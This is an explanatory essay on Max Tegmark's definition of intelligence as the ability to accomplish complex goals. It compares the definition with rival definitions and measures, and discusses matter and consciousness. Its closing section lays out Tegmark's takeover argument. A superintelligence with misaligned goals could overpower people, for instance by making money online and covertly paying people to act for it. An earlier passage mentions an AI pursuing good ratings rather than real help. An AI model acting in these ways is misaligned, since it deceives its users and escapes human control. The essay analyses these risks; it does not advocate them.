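# Max Tegmark's definition of intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals

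## Where the definition comes from and what it is for

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, known first for his work in cosmology and later for his warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). In 2014 he and four others founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose first major goal was to bring AI safety research into the mainstream. His book *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes for general readers where AI might lead. The title refers to the last of three stages of life. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, gets both its body and its behaviour from evolution. Life 2.0, meaning people, gets its body from evolution but designs much of its behaviour through learning. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, would design both.

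In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". He applies this definition to people, animals and machines, and bases much of what he says about advanced AI on it.

### The panel that could not agree

Chapter 2 opens at a symposium on AI organised by the Swedish Nobel Foundation, where Tegmark and his wife heard a panel of leading researchers argue at length over what intelligence is without reaching agreement. Tegmark does not name the event, but it was probably the Nobel Week Dialogue of December 2015, "The Future of Intelligence", held in Gothenburg according to Clifton-Thornton's *Experts and audience agree AI is an opportunity, not a threat*. Chita-Tegmark (2015) recalled in *What's so exciting about AI?* that "What is intelligence?" was one of the topics. The speakers included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

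Tegmark infers that there is no undisputed "correct" definition. The anecdote supports only "undisputed", since experts can disagree about a question that has a right answer. But definitions are a special case. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already written in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) that it is hard to find any objective sense in which one definition could be the correct one. They still thought some definitions were better than others because they were more concise, precise or general.

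Tegmark cares most about the definition's generality. He lists eight rival definitions (capacity for logic, understanding, planning, emotional knowledge, self-awareness, creativity, problem solving and learning) and says that he wants a view "not limited to the sorts of intelligence that exist so far". His book ranges from bacteria to machines that nobody has built, and a definition modelled on human beings would prejudge some of the questions he wants to ask. He also told the interviewer in Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0* that he likes "this really broad definition".

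### A stipulation, and the terms that depend on it

In his definition, Tegmark is stipulating how he will use the word "intelligence". Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, separates "dictionary definitions", which describe how people commonly use a concept, from "working definitions", which prescribe a use for some purpose. Tegmark's is a working definition. It first appears in chapter 1, in a glossary that he calls a cheat sheet, and he does not claim his definitions are better than anyone else's. He gives them because he has seen too many arguments about AI in which two people use the same word in different senses without noticing.

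A stipulated definition can be bad even though it cannot be false. Wang, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, holds that a working definition should be close to the ordinary concept, exact, fruitful and simple. Tegmark's definition is simple, at five words, but it is harder to judge whether it is exact and close to the ordinary concept.

Tegmark is a little less modest at the end of chapter 2. He complains about critics who say after each new machine success that it isn't real intelligence, and who in effect define intelligence as whatever computers still can't do. Since he doesn't claim that his own definition is better, he can hardly call theirs wrong, but he can fairly object that they keep changing it.

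Six further entries in the glossary build on the first:

| Term | Meaning in *Life 3.0* | What it adds to "ability to accomplish complex goals" |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Intelligence that is not biological | A limit on what kind of thing has the ability |
| Narrow intelligence | Ability to accomplish a small set of goals, such as playing chess or driving a car | A limit on the goals |
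| General intelligence | Ability to accomplish virtually any goal, including learning | Almost no limit on the goals |
| Universal intelligence | Ability to acquire general intelligence, given data and resources | A capacity to gain abilities the system lacks |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans | A human standard of performance |
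| Superintelligence | General intelligence far beyond the human level | A much higher standard |

Universal intelligence, unlike the other entries, is a potential. A system could have it and still be poor at most things, as long as it could improve itself given enough time and resources. Tegmark sets the threshold at the skill needed to design AI. He models the idea on Alan Turing's proof that any computer with a certain minimum set of operations can, given the right program and enough time and memory, do whatever any other computer can do. The term can be confusing because Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) uses it for a measure of how well an agent performs across many environments.

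AGI is the first term in the chain that Tegmark defines by comparison with humans, and he words the definition in two ways. In the glossary, AGI can do any *cognitive task* as well as humans. In chapter 2, where he credits Legg, Mark Gubrud and Ben Goertzel with popularising the term, it can accomplish any *goal* as well as humans. Winning a wrestling match is a goal but not a cognitive task, so a machine without a body could meet the glossary's definition and fail the one in chapter 2. The glossary's wording is easier to turn into a test. *A Definition of AGI*, a later paper by Hendrycks and a group that included Tegmark, takes a similar approach. It assesses whether a system matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, using adapted versions of tests designed for people to check ten cognitive domains.

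Tegmark defines general intelligence as an ability to accomplish goals, so a superintelligence is by definition very good at reaching whatever goals it has. He relies on this when he argues about risk, and it is a large part of the definition's purpose.

### Earlier definitions in similar words

Definitions of intelligence in terms of goals were common in AI research long before 2017. Legg and Hutter gathered some seventy definitions and sorted them by whether they came from dictionaries and other collective bodies, psychologists or AI researchers. The word "goal" appears in nine of the eighteen definitions by AI researchers but only two of the thirty-five by psychologists.

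Psychologists more often write about learning and adapting. W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as an organism's ability "to solve new problems", and W. F. Dearborn defined it as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter describe the most common expert view of human intelligence as the ability to operate successfully in uncertain environments by learning from experience. Tegmark's definition doesn't mention novelty or learning. A machine with a few difficult skills built in would be intelligent in his sense even if it never improved at any of them. He includes learning only in general intelligence. Of the psychologists, Robert Sternberg comes closest to Tegmark, defining intelligence as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain", within a particular social and cultural setting.

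In *Structure of Intelligence* (1993), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that being well adapted to an environment is not enough for intelligence, since the cockroach is very well adapted to its environment, probably better than people are. His own best-known definition, which Legg and Hutter quote from a 2006 book, is "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". This is nearly Tegmark's phrase, but it adds the environment. Goertzel's mailing-list post *intelligence* (2002) gives two versions, and the shorter is even closer to Tegmark's because it leaves the environment out: "The ability to achieve a variety of complex goals."

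There is no evidence that Tegmark borrowed the definition. He names no source where he introduces it, and he mentions Goertzel there only in connection with the term "AGI". Many researchers were already defining intelligence by goals, so he could easily have arrived at the wording himself.

The difference between the two phrases is more interesting than the question of credit. Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, explains that his definition has two scales. Other things being equal, a system is more intelligent the more complex the set of goals it can achieve, and also the more complex the set of environments in which it can achieve them. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, turns this into a formula. Without a factor for the time over which one judges each goal, an agent's score is

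Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(μ, g)

where the sum runs over environments μ and goals g. V(μ, g) is how far one expects the agent to achieve goal g in environment μ. The weight ν(μ) says how much that environment counts, and γ(g, μ) how much that goal counts in that environment. What "complex" means depends on the choice of these weights.

Tegmark's definition keeps the goals in Goertzel's and drops the environments. This loses little in one way, because a goal can include its surroundings. Goertzel would treat crossing an empty car park and crossing a city at rush hour as one goal in two environments, but under Tegmark's definition they can count as two goals. Still, Goertzel had a use for the environment as a separate condition. In 1993 he used it to explain why a championship chess program fell short of intelligence in the psychological sense. He argued that the program's world consists of arrangements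 of a few kinds of piece and is highly predictable, whereas a rat can find its way through the streets of New York. Tegmark has to make the same point with his distinction between narrow and general intelligence.

By the 2021 paper, Goertzel himself had come to see skill at achieving goals as only one aspect of intelligence. He says in it that no single quantity can capture the whole.

### Does it take in its rivals?

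Tegmark claims that his definition is broad enough to include all the others he has listed, because understanding, self-awareness, problem solving and learning are themselves complex goals that one might have. He applies the same argument to the Oxford dictionary's "ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills", since applying knowledge and skills can also be a goal.

This is right for learning and problem solving. A person can set out to learn Portuguese and make some progress or none. Self-awareness fits less easily. It can mean describing one's own states and abilities accurately, which a system can succeed or fail at. But if it means having an inner life, it is hard to see as an accomplishment, and Tegmark leaves subjective experience out of his definition anyway.

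The claim fails for the definition of intelligence as a capacity for understanding. People who use that definition mean that whatever understands is intelligent and whatever lacks understanding isn't. Tegmark can accommodate the first half but rejects the second, as his examples show. In chapter 3 he describes an AI system from DeepMind that learned the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks. The system received the score and a list of numbers for the colours on the screen. It had no concept of a ball, a brick or a game, but it discovered that the best strategy was to drill a hole through one side of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind it. Tegmark writes that it "was growing more intelligent in front of my eyes", if only in a very narrow sense. Someone who requires understanding would deny that it was intelligent. The same system is intelligent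 under one definition and not under the other, so neither definition can include the other.

According to *What is AI, what is it not* (2025), a common criticism of Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition of intelligence is that a system may seem intelligent "without really understanding anything".

Legg and Hutter account for understanding in a better way. They treat learning, adapting and understanding as means by which an agent succeeds in a wide range of environments, so any definition that demands such success already implies them. On this view, a lack of understanding ought to show up sooner or later as failure at something else. Tegmark gives an example with the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". He then changes "feared" to "advocated", and asks who "they" refers to each time. The AI systems of 2017 did very badly on such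 questions, which he attributed to their lack of common sense. Understanding matters here because other goals depend on it, whether or not it is itself anyone's goal.

Other definitions in the 2007 collection fall outside Tegmark's for different reasons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil requires the optimal use of limited resources, including time, while Tegmark's definition has no such requirement. The psychologist Arthur Jensen takes intelligence to be a general factor in all types of performance, which fits badly with Tegmark's view that no single number can measure it. Tegmark did not say his definition could include these two, so their exclusion doesn't contradict him, but it shows that a very broad definition can still conflict with others.

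The method is also open to question, because any capacity becomes a goal once one puts "the goal of" in front of it. This works as well for pole vaulting as for understanding and learning, so it reveals nothing in particular about intelligence. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had guarded against this by speaking only of the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. Wang warns in general terms that making the concept as broad as possible would leave it "vacant and trivial", and notes that most people do not call an ordinary program for sorting or arithmetic intelligent. Tegmark accepts such cases, remarking in a footnote that even a pocket calculator is a human-level AI in the narrow sense. Only the word "complex" in his definition could exclude the calculator, and he says that he left it vague on purpose.

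Tegmark would reply that he meant the definition to be broad. He wanted a term that would not rule out unfamiliar kinds of mind before the discussion began. Wang agrees at least that a definition would be useless for AI if it were so centred on human beings that it made non-human intelligence impossible. Tegmark's definition still has content, because it conflicts with Jensen's and with any that requires understanding. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends its own new definition along similar lines against the objection that it merely redefines intelligence. It answers that the critic presupposes some "real" intelligence that the definition misses, although there is no consensus on what that is. It adds that the quantity it measures is useful for explanation either way.

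That seems a reasonable defence of a stipulated definition, as long as Tegmark remembers that he stipulated it. When he says that machines could become as intelligent as people, he means that they could become as good at accomplishing complex goals. A critic who thinks intelligence requires understanding can accept that claim and still deny that the machines would be intelligent.

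## How the definition works: goals, complexity and a range of abilities

"Goals" is the word in Tegmark's definition that causes the most argument, because people often deny that a machine can have any.

### What it takes to have a goal

Tegmark says a system has a goal if it shows goal-oriented behaviour, which his glossary defines as behaviour that is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause. Even a heat-seeking missile qualifies. To explain its path by causes, one would have to follow the signal from the heat sensor through the electronics to the fins, and repeat this for every turn. It is much easier to say that the missile is trying to hit the aircraft. This explanation also predicts what the missile will do if the aircraft banks left, and it doesn't require the missile to feel a desire. Tegmark adds that someone being chased by such a missile would not be reassured to hear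 that machines can't have goals.

A goal can also come from somebody else. Tegmark imagines a household robot that has no goals of its own and does whatever its owner asks. The owner asks for the perfect Italian dinner. The robot looks up recipes, finds out how to get to the nearest supermarket and how to strain pasta, buys the ingredients and cooks a good meal. Tegmark expects the owner to call it intelligent even though the original goal was the owner's. In his view, the robot adopted that goal when the owner asked, then divided it into smaller goals of its own, such as paying at the till and grating the cheese.

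Under Tegmark's definition, a machine can be intelligent even if it only carries out other people's purposes. Some people object to this, but an employee also carries out an employer's purposes, and that work can still take intelligence. The definition also has to cover goals a system could take on, as well as those it has now. For example, a person who never plays chess still has some ability at it. A heat-seeking missile can take on only one kind of goal, so its range of abilities is very narrow.

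The weak point is the phrase "more easily explained", since what is easy depends on who is explaining. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), accepted this openly in a 2016 note on the definition of intelligence. Matuschak summarises the argument in *Rich Sutton*. Sutton asks how anyone can know whether a system has goals, and whether a thermostat is trying to achieve one. He borrows his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that having a goal depends on the relation between an object and an observer. Someone who lives in the house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to maintain a temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its mechanism. For Sutton, a goal-seeking system is one that people can understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms, which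 is very close to Tegmark's glossary entry.

The observer affects which goals we credit the thermostat with, but not its ability to achieve them. Once someone has named a goal, such as keeping the bedroom at 19 degrees, the thermostat either manages it or doesn't, and the resident and the technician can read the same thermometer. Since Tegmark's definition concerns ability, this much dependence on observers isn't a serious problem for it. A harder problem arises when nobody knows a system's goals, because several may fit its behaviour equally well. For example, an AI system that has been helpful so far might be aiming to help its users or to get good ratings from them.

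In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object to taking goals as given. They were criticising Legg and Hutter's definition and Goertzel's similar one, but the objection applies equally to Tegmark's. They argue that defining a goal already defines a problem, and that general intelligence begins earlier, "in the formation or identification of the problems to be solved". They reject a single universal goal as a solution because whatever an agent did to serve one part of it would work against another. An agent needs some definite goals before it can act intelligently, and it may acquire them gradually, for instance while dealing with other agents whose goals are also still forming.

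Tegmark could answer that finding a good problem is itself a goal, one that supervisors set for doctoral students and that some students are much better at than others. His definition still leaves out how a baby comes to have aims before anyone can set her any, which is closer to what Weinbaum and Veitas have in mind. But they describe their own concept as "one that can never be spoken of clearly", so it would be hard to use it to compare one machine with another. Tegmark's narrower notion seems enough for examining what advanced machines could do with whatever goals they have, but it isn't enough to explain how they might come to have bad ones.

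### How complex is complex?

Tegmark left "complex" vague because he doesn't think a sharp line between intelligence and its absence would be interesting. He uses the ability to speak as an example. Newborns don't have it and radio hosts do, but a toddler who can speak ten words, or five hundred, is harder to classify. He would rather measure how good a system is at each goal than decide whether it counts as intelligent.

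The toddler is an odd example, though, because it shows that people can be better or worse at one goal, whereas "complex" describes the goal itself. A thermostat achieves its goal extremely well, so if it isn't very intelligent, this must be because the goal is so simple. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) make the same point about animals. They describe a "Resilient Idiot" approach, in which a creature with simple goals and a stable environment, such as a nematode worm or a shellfish, can thrive on simple strategies. So measuring degrees of ability can't replace the word "complex" in the definition.

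Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, try to be more exact. They want to help policymakers and developers tell different kinds of AI agent apart, and goal complexity is one of four properties that they grade. Their scale has six levels:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | It pursues no goal |
| 1 | It pursues a single goal fairly directly |
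| 2 | It pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
| 3 | It breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly |
| 4 | It handles many subgoals, some of them hard, and has to balance them and put them in order |
| 5 | It can also generate goals of its own without limit and interpret underspecified objectives |

The heat-seeking missile would probably be at level 1. The dinner robot reaches at least level 3, and level 4 if the pasta and the sauce have to be ready together. But "the perfect Italian dinner" is also an underspecified objective, and interpreting such objectives belongs to level 5. So does generating one's own goals, which this robot can't do. Weinbaum and Veitas would object to the scale putting goal formation at the top, because they think intelligence starts there.

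Placing a system on these levels takes judgement, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest properties that one could measure. One is the length of the plan, compared with what people need for similar tasks. Another is the number of aims the agent has to trade off. A search drone, for example, must cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. They also mention constraints of the form "achieve X without letting Y happen" and the length of the shortest description of the goal. These measures needn't agree. For example, copying out a telephone directory has a much longer description than winning at Go, whose rules fit on a page, even though winning at Go is much harder.

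Tegmark describes another problem with comparing goals by human effort. Multiplying 314,159 by 271,828 feels much harder than recognising a friend in a photo, yet computers overtook people at arithmetic decades before they matched them at recognising images. This is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tegmark argues that tasks such as seeing and moving feel easy because the brain devotes more than a quarter of its hardware to them. A scale based on human effort would give a machine too much credit for the multiplication and too little for recognising the friend. There may be no scale of complexity that is fair to both people and machines, which is a better reason for leaving "complex" vague than the toddler example.

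### Comparing systems without an IQ

Tegmark argues that because there are many possible goals, there are many possible types of intelligence, and it "makes no sense" to measure them by a single number such as an IQ. In a footnote he compares this to an imaginary "athletic quotient", or AQ, that would measure every kind of Olympic ability, so that whoever scored highest would win gold in every event.

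This is a little unfair to IQ, which doesn't imply that the person with the highest score will be best at everything. IQ is useful because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter say that standard intelligence tests give consistent results when professionals use them properly, and predict people's performance on many demanding mental tasks. But they also think such tests are clearly inappropriate for a monkey or a new learning algorithm. Tegmark's point is much stronger here. The skill of IBM's computer Deep Blue at chess was no guide to its skill at other games. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it couldn't have beaten a four-year-old at noughts and crosses.

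In place of an IQ, Tegmark proposes an ability spectrum, which lists a system's degree of skill at each goal separately. He still allows some comparisons. One system is more intelligent than another if it is at least as good at every goal and strictly better at one or more. Suppose that four systems get these invented scores out of 100:

| System | Chess | Go | Translation | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
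| Chess program | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go program | 0 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined program | 96 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | 60 | 40 | 70 | 80 |

The combined program is more intelligent than the chess program because it is better at chess and Go and no worse at anything else. It is also more intelligent than the Go program because it is equally good at Go and better at chess. But the rule does not rank the chess program against the Go program, or the combined program against the person, who is worse at two of the goals and better at the other two. Mathematicians call this a partial order because not every pair can be ranked.

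One could rank the two by their average scores, which are 62.5 for the person and 47.75 for the combined program. But this treats the four goals as equally important. If chess and Go counted for 40% each and translation and cooking for 10% each, the program would win by 76.4 to 55. The abilities are the same in both calculations, so the change in ranking comes entirely from the weights.

Tegmark's rule doesn't require weighting the goals, but it leaves most pairs unranked. If "all goals" is taken literally, one odd exception prevents a ranking. For example, playing chess well on a 1990s computer is a goal, and the chess program might be better at it than the combined program. Tegmark doesn't always follow the rule himself. He writes that people control tigers because people are smarter, but a tiger is better than any person at bringing down a deer unarmed, so by his rule neither is more intelligent.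 Presumably he means only mental goals, and the rule needs some such restriction to be of much use.

Legg and Hutter choose the weights and accept a single score. Their measure in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(μ, π) is the total reward that one expects the agent π to earn in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. There is no separate term for goals, because each environment determines what earns a reward.

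Take just two environments, a simple one with K = 2 and a more complex one with K = 5. Their weights are 0.25 and 0.03125. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while agent B earns 0.4 and 1.0. Their scores are

A: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1 ≈ 0.228

B: 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.03125 × 1.0 ≈ 0.131

A scores much higher than B, although neither agent is better in both environments and Tegmark's rule would not rank them. With equal weights, B would have scored higher, by 1.4 to 1.0.

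Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so an agent's score depends mostly on how well it does in simple environments. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, and because intelligent agents ought to prefer simple explanations. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Still, the weighting looks odd beside Tegmark's definition, in which complex goals are the ones that count. Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can only play chess, which carries little weight.

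If one treats each environment as a goal, the score agrees with Tegmark's rule wherever the rule gives a ranking. This is because all the weights are positive, so an agent that is at least as good in every environment and better in one always gets the higher score. The score also ranks the remaining pairs, but those rankings are only as good as the weights. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter admit that nobody can compute the weights exactly, and that they depend on which reference computer one uses to measure the descriptions, so choosing a different computer can reverse the ranking of two agents. Tegmark still goes too far in saying that a single number makes no sense. It makes sense once someone has chosen the weights, though they then have to defend the choice.

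### What counts as ability

Money and strength also help people accomplish goals. A millionaire can cross the Atlantic tomorrow more easily than an equally clever person with no savings. Taken literally, Tegmark's definition makes the millionaire more intelligent. McCarthy avoids this result by restricting intelligence to the "computational part" of the ability. Tegmark seems to intend the same restriction. He reports the common view among AI researchers that intelligence is ultimately about information and computation, and most of his chapter 2 explains how matter can compute. His definition would have been better if it had included the restriction.

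McCarthy's restriction isn't always easy to apply. If the dinner robot drops the pasta, the fault may lie in its planning or its grip. To separate the two, one can give the systems being compared the same body, budget and tools. This matters a lot for current AI, because developers can change a system's tools without changing the underlying model, so the system's score partly reflects its tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and environment.

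The AI researcher François Chollet has a different objection. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience, rather than by which skills it has. With enough built-in knowledge or experience, developers can produce a high level of skill at almost any single task, so skill alone shows little about intelligence. Deep Blue was highly intelligent within chess by Tegmark's definition but had hardly any intelligence by Chollet's. Tegmark notes that a team of people created its skill and that its main advantages were in memory and computation, not learning. Magnus Carlsen, by contrast, lost his first game of chess at five and was world champion eighteen years later.

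Tegmark can accommodate some of this by adding goals such as learning an unfamiliar game in an hour, which is a task one can set, and he already includes learning in general intelligence. He and Chollet would still disagree about a system that knows a great deal but learns very little. Crosby and Shevlin describe a "Resilient Expert", which has rich stores of knowledge and several mechanisms for solving any problem it meets. They count it as intelligent, and so would Tegmark. This seems right, since a doctor who stopped learning years ago but still diagnoses nearly every patient correctly is still intelligent. Chollet's measure may better predict how a system will cope with something new, though.

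A definition of intelligence can also leave goals out. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* proposes a measure called "intelligence density". It is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of the system's full description. A table of the products of single digits takes about 700 bits and gives 100 answers. The usual method of long multiplication takes about 800 bits, including the table, and works for numbers of any length, so its density keeps growing as the numbers get longer. On this view, intelligence is the capacity that makes achieving goals possible, and it can be measured before anyone specifies a goal.

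A definition of intelligence that leaves out goals has no standard for calling an answer wrong. The measure in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* does not include correctness, and the paper calls a system that generalises widely but gives wrong answers "poorly calibrated" rather than unintelligent. A program that applied a faulty rule for multiplication to numbers of any length could score as well as one that multiplied correctly. Tegmark would give the faulty program no credit for multiplication, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by ability.

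### Best performance and reliable performance

In 2017 Tegmark could draw a fairly simple contrast between narrow machine intelligence and broad human intelligence. Each AI system was good at one thing or a few similar things. Deep Blue played chess, and DeepMind's game-playing system practised forty-nine Atari games and learned to outplay human testers at twenty-nine. A healthy child, given enough training, could get fairly good at any game, language, sport or vocation.

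That picture was out of date by late 2026, when a single leading model could write software, translate, do mathematics and answer questions on most subjects. It is less clear what a score for such a model's ability should measure. The model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on a second try or when the question is reworded, so its "ability" could mean either the best it can do or what it can do reliably.

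Tegmark's definition doesn't specify whether the ability spectrum should record success on a single try or consistent success, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose one model scores 98 on a single try and 80 when it has to be consistent, while another scores 95 and 90. The first model ranks higher on a single try but lower on consistency. Legg and Hutter's expected reward is an average, so an occasional failure lowers it only slightly, however much that failure matters to the user.

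How reliable a system needs to be depends on the task. A mathematician who can check a proof needs the machine to find it only once, but a driverless car has to notice every cyclist. Tegmark could account for this by including the required reliability in the goal, so that noticing one cyclist and noticing ten thousand in a row count as separate goals in the spectrum. A system could then do very well on the first and badly on the second.

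## Why matter and consciousness are left out, and how competence becomes the danger

Tegmark defines intelligence by what a system can accomplish, so it makes no difference whether the system has a brain or a processor, or whether it feels anything. He argues separately for each omission, and both matter to his account of risk.

### Matter

Tegmark argues that computation has what he calls substrate independence, meaning that it depends on how matter is arranged and not on which matter it is. *Substrate-Independence* (Tegmark, 2017), a short essay for the website Edge, starts with the example of waves. A physicist can calculate how a sound fades with distance, bends through a doorway or echoes off a wall without knowing what air consists of. The only fact about the air that enters the wave equation is the speed of the wave, about 300 metres per second. Physicists used this equation before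 they had established that atoms exist. A sound wave still needs a gas or some other material to travel in, but most details of the material make no difference.

Computation is similar. In chapter 2, Tegmark describes it as turning one memory state into another. Many things can serve as memory. A ball that can rest in any of sixteen valleys stores four bits, and so do four balls with two valleys each. A NAND gate processes bits by taking two of them and giving 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Three switches, a battery and an electromagnet are enough to make one, though modern computers use transistors. Computer scientists have proved that enough NAND gates, suitably connected, can compute any well-defined function. Networks of very simple artificial neurons can also approximate any function as closely as one likes. This is why engineers have repeatedly been able to replace computer hardware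 without changing the software.

Hardly anyone disputes this much. Tegmark then concludes that intelligence "doesn't require flesh, blood or carbon atoms". This conclusion needs a further premise, that intelligence consists in processing information. The wave example can't establish that premise, because many things do depend on their material. A computer that simulates a stomach, for instance, doesn't digest any food.

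Tegmark's definition makes the premise easier to defend. Choosing a chess move is a function from a position to a move, and a move calculated by a computer is a real chess move. The same goes for translating a letter or diagnosing a disease. If one also restricts intelligence to the "computational part" of an ability, as John McCarthy did, the premise is close to true by definition, but how much of what people can do is computational remains an open question. In 2017 Tegmark could point to image classification, Go, speech recognition, translation and driving as things machines were becoming able to do. The general-purpose models of late 2026 are much better evidence.

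Hardware does matter for speed. The theorems guarantee an answer given enough time and memory, but most goals have deadlines. A computer made of electromagnets could in principle find the same chess move as a modern processor, but it would lose on time. By Tegmark's definition, it would be worse at chess even though it ran the same program. This doesn't support the view that intelligence needs biological tissue, since electronics are very fast.

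### Consciousness

Tegmark defines consciousness as subjective experience, meaning that a system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system. In chapter 1 he separates this from intelligence with the example of a driverless car. If the car hits a pedestrian, it makes no difference to the pedestrian whether the car felt anything. He concludes that consciousness is irrelevant to AI risk, because an AI affects people through what it does.

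Experience and successful behaviour can also occur separately in people. In chapter 8 Tegmark points out that a dreaming person has experiences while doing practically nothing. An eyelid can close against an approaching object within a tenth of a second, but consciously seeing a complex object takes about a quarter of a second, so the blink protects the eye before the person knows about the danger. But blinking doesn't show that a system could do everything people do without any experience.

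If some abilities required consciousness, whether machines can be conscious would affect how capable, and so how dangerous, they could become. "Irrelevant" is therefore a little too strong. Beliefs about consciousness could also affect the risk. In *Max Tegmark*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview about the book, Tegmark asks whether people would prefer an unconscious household robot so that they needn't feel guilty about switching it off. Someone who thought a dangerous AI could suffer might hesitate to shut it down, even if it felt nothing.

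Tegmark also has a view about consciousness, but his definition of intelligence doesn't depend on it. He thinks consciousness is the way information feels when a system processes it in certain complex ways. If this is right, experience depends only on the structure of the processing, and that structure doesn't depend on any particular matter, so Tegmark calls consciousness "substrate-independent twice over". He doesn't claim to know which kinds of processing are enough, but in chapter 8 he gives four conditions he would bet are necessary. A conscious system must be able to store a substantial amount of information and to process it, must be fairly independent of the rest of the world, and can't consist of nearly independent parts.

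The last condition comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whose integrated information theory fits awkwardly with Tegmark's view. According to Tononi, experience depends on how the hardware is wired, and today's computers can't be conscious because of the way their logic gates connect. Even a robot that perfectly simulated every neuron in someone's brain would act just like that person and feel nothing. Tegmark reports a reply by the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. If surgeons replaced a brain bit by bit with digital parts that simulated the originals perfectly, the patient's behaviour couldn't change. The patient could therefore never mention that half of the visual field had disappeared, even if it had. This would be very strange, but it isn't a contradiction. Shanahan admits that the same objection applies to any theory on which something can act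 conscious without being conscious.

Consciousness still matters morally. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Tegmark imagines a hospital that paralyses surgical patients and later erases their memory of the operation, but gives them nothing for the pain. They would lie as still as patients under a proper anaesthetic, yet nobody would agree to this treatment. In chapter 8, Tegmark says that whether machines should have rights depends crucially on whether they can suffer or feel joy. He also worries that intelligent machines might spread through the universe with nobody to experience it.

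### Seth's objection

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. He argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that brains may do things that digital computers can only approximate. Only the order of the steps matters in computation as Alan Turing described it, but in a brain their exact timing may matter too, as may continuous electromagnetic fields and the chemicals that diffuse between cells. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces Seth's ideas, gives the example of neurons that interact with metabolism, which a complete simulation of a brain would therefore have to include. Tegmark's view depends on "information processing", a term Seth finds unhelpfully vague, partly because people can apply information theory to almost anything.

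Seth's alternative is biological naturalism, the idea that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He accepts that life need not be carbon-based, so the "carbon-chauvinism" that Tegmark rejects in his Edge essay does not describe Seth's view. Seth thinks conscious machines would probably have to be more like living things than today's computers are, though he doesn't claim to have shown that machine consciousness is impossible. In his view, people expect machines to become conscious as they become smarter partly because people think of themselves as both conscious and intelligent, and assume that the two go together.

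Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth considers might not be unique to living systems. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* adds that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function. That is true, but it counts against Seth only if function is what matters for consciousness, which is the point in dispute. An experiment Tegmark suggests might help. It would test whether a theory of consciousness can predict which information in a person's brain the person is aware of. But he accepts that applying such a theory to machines would be a major extrapolation.

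Tegmark's definition of intelligence doesn't depend on who is right. Seth himself adopts Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition and takes intelligence to be about what a system does. He thinks consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence, but treats the two as distinct. So he and Tegmark could agree that a machine was highly intelligent but disagree about whether it felt anything.

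### From competence to danger

In chapters 1 and 7, Tegmark argues that the real danger of advanced AI is competence and not malice. With the value-neutrality that he adds in chapter 2, the argument has four steps:

1. A superintelligence is by definition very good at attaining its goals.
2. The definition is neutral about whether those goals are good or bad.
3. Where goals conflict, the more capable party tends to prevail.
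4. So misaligned goals are enough to make a superintelligence dangerous, even if it has no malice, no feelings and no robot body.

Tegmark gives the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who finds an anthill in the area to be flooded. This person doesn't hate ants, but the ants drown anyway. He also argues that intelligence brings control. People control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, and could lose control if they were no longer the smartest. A heat-seeking missile is dangerous without feeling anything, and an AI wouldn't even need a body. With an internet connection, it could make money on the financial markets and pay people to do physical work without their knowing who they were working for.

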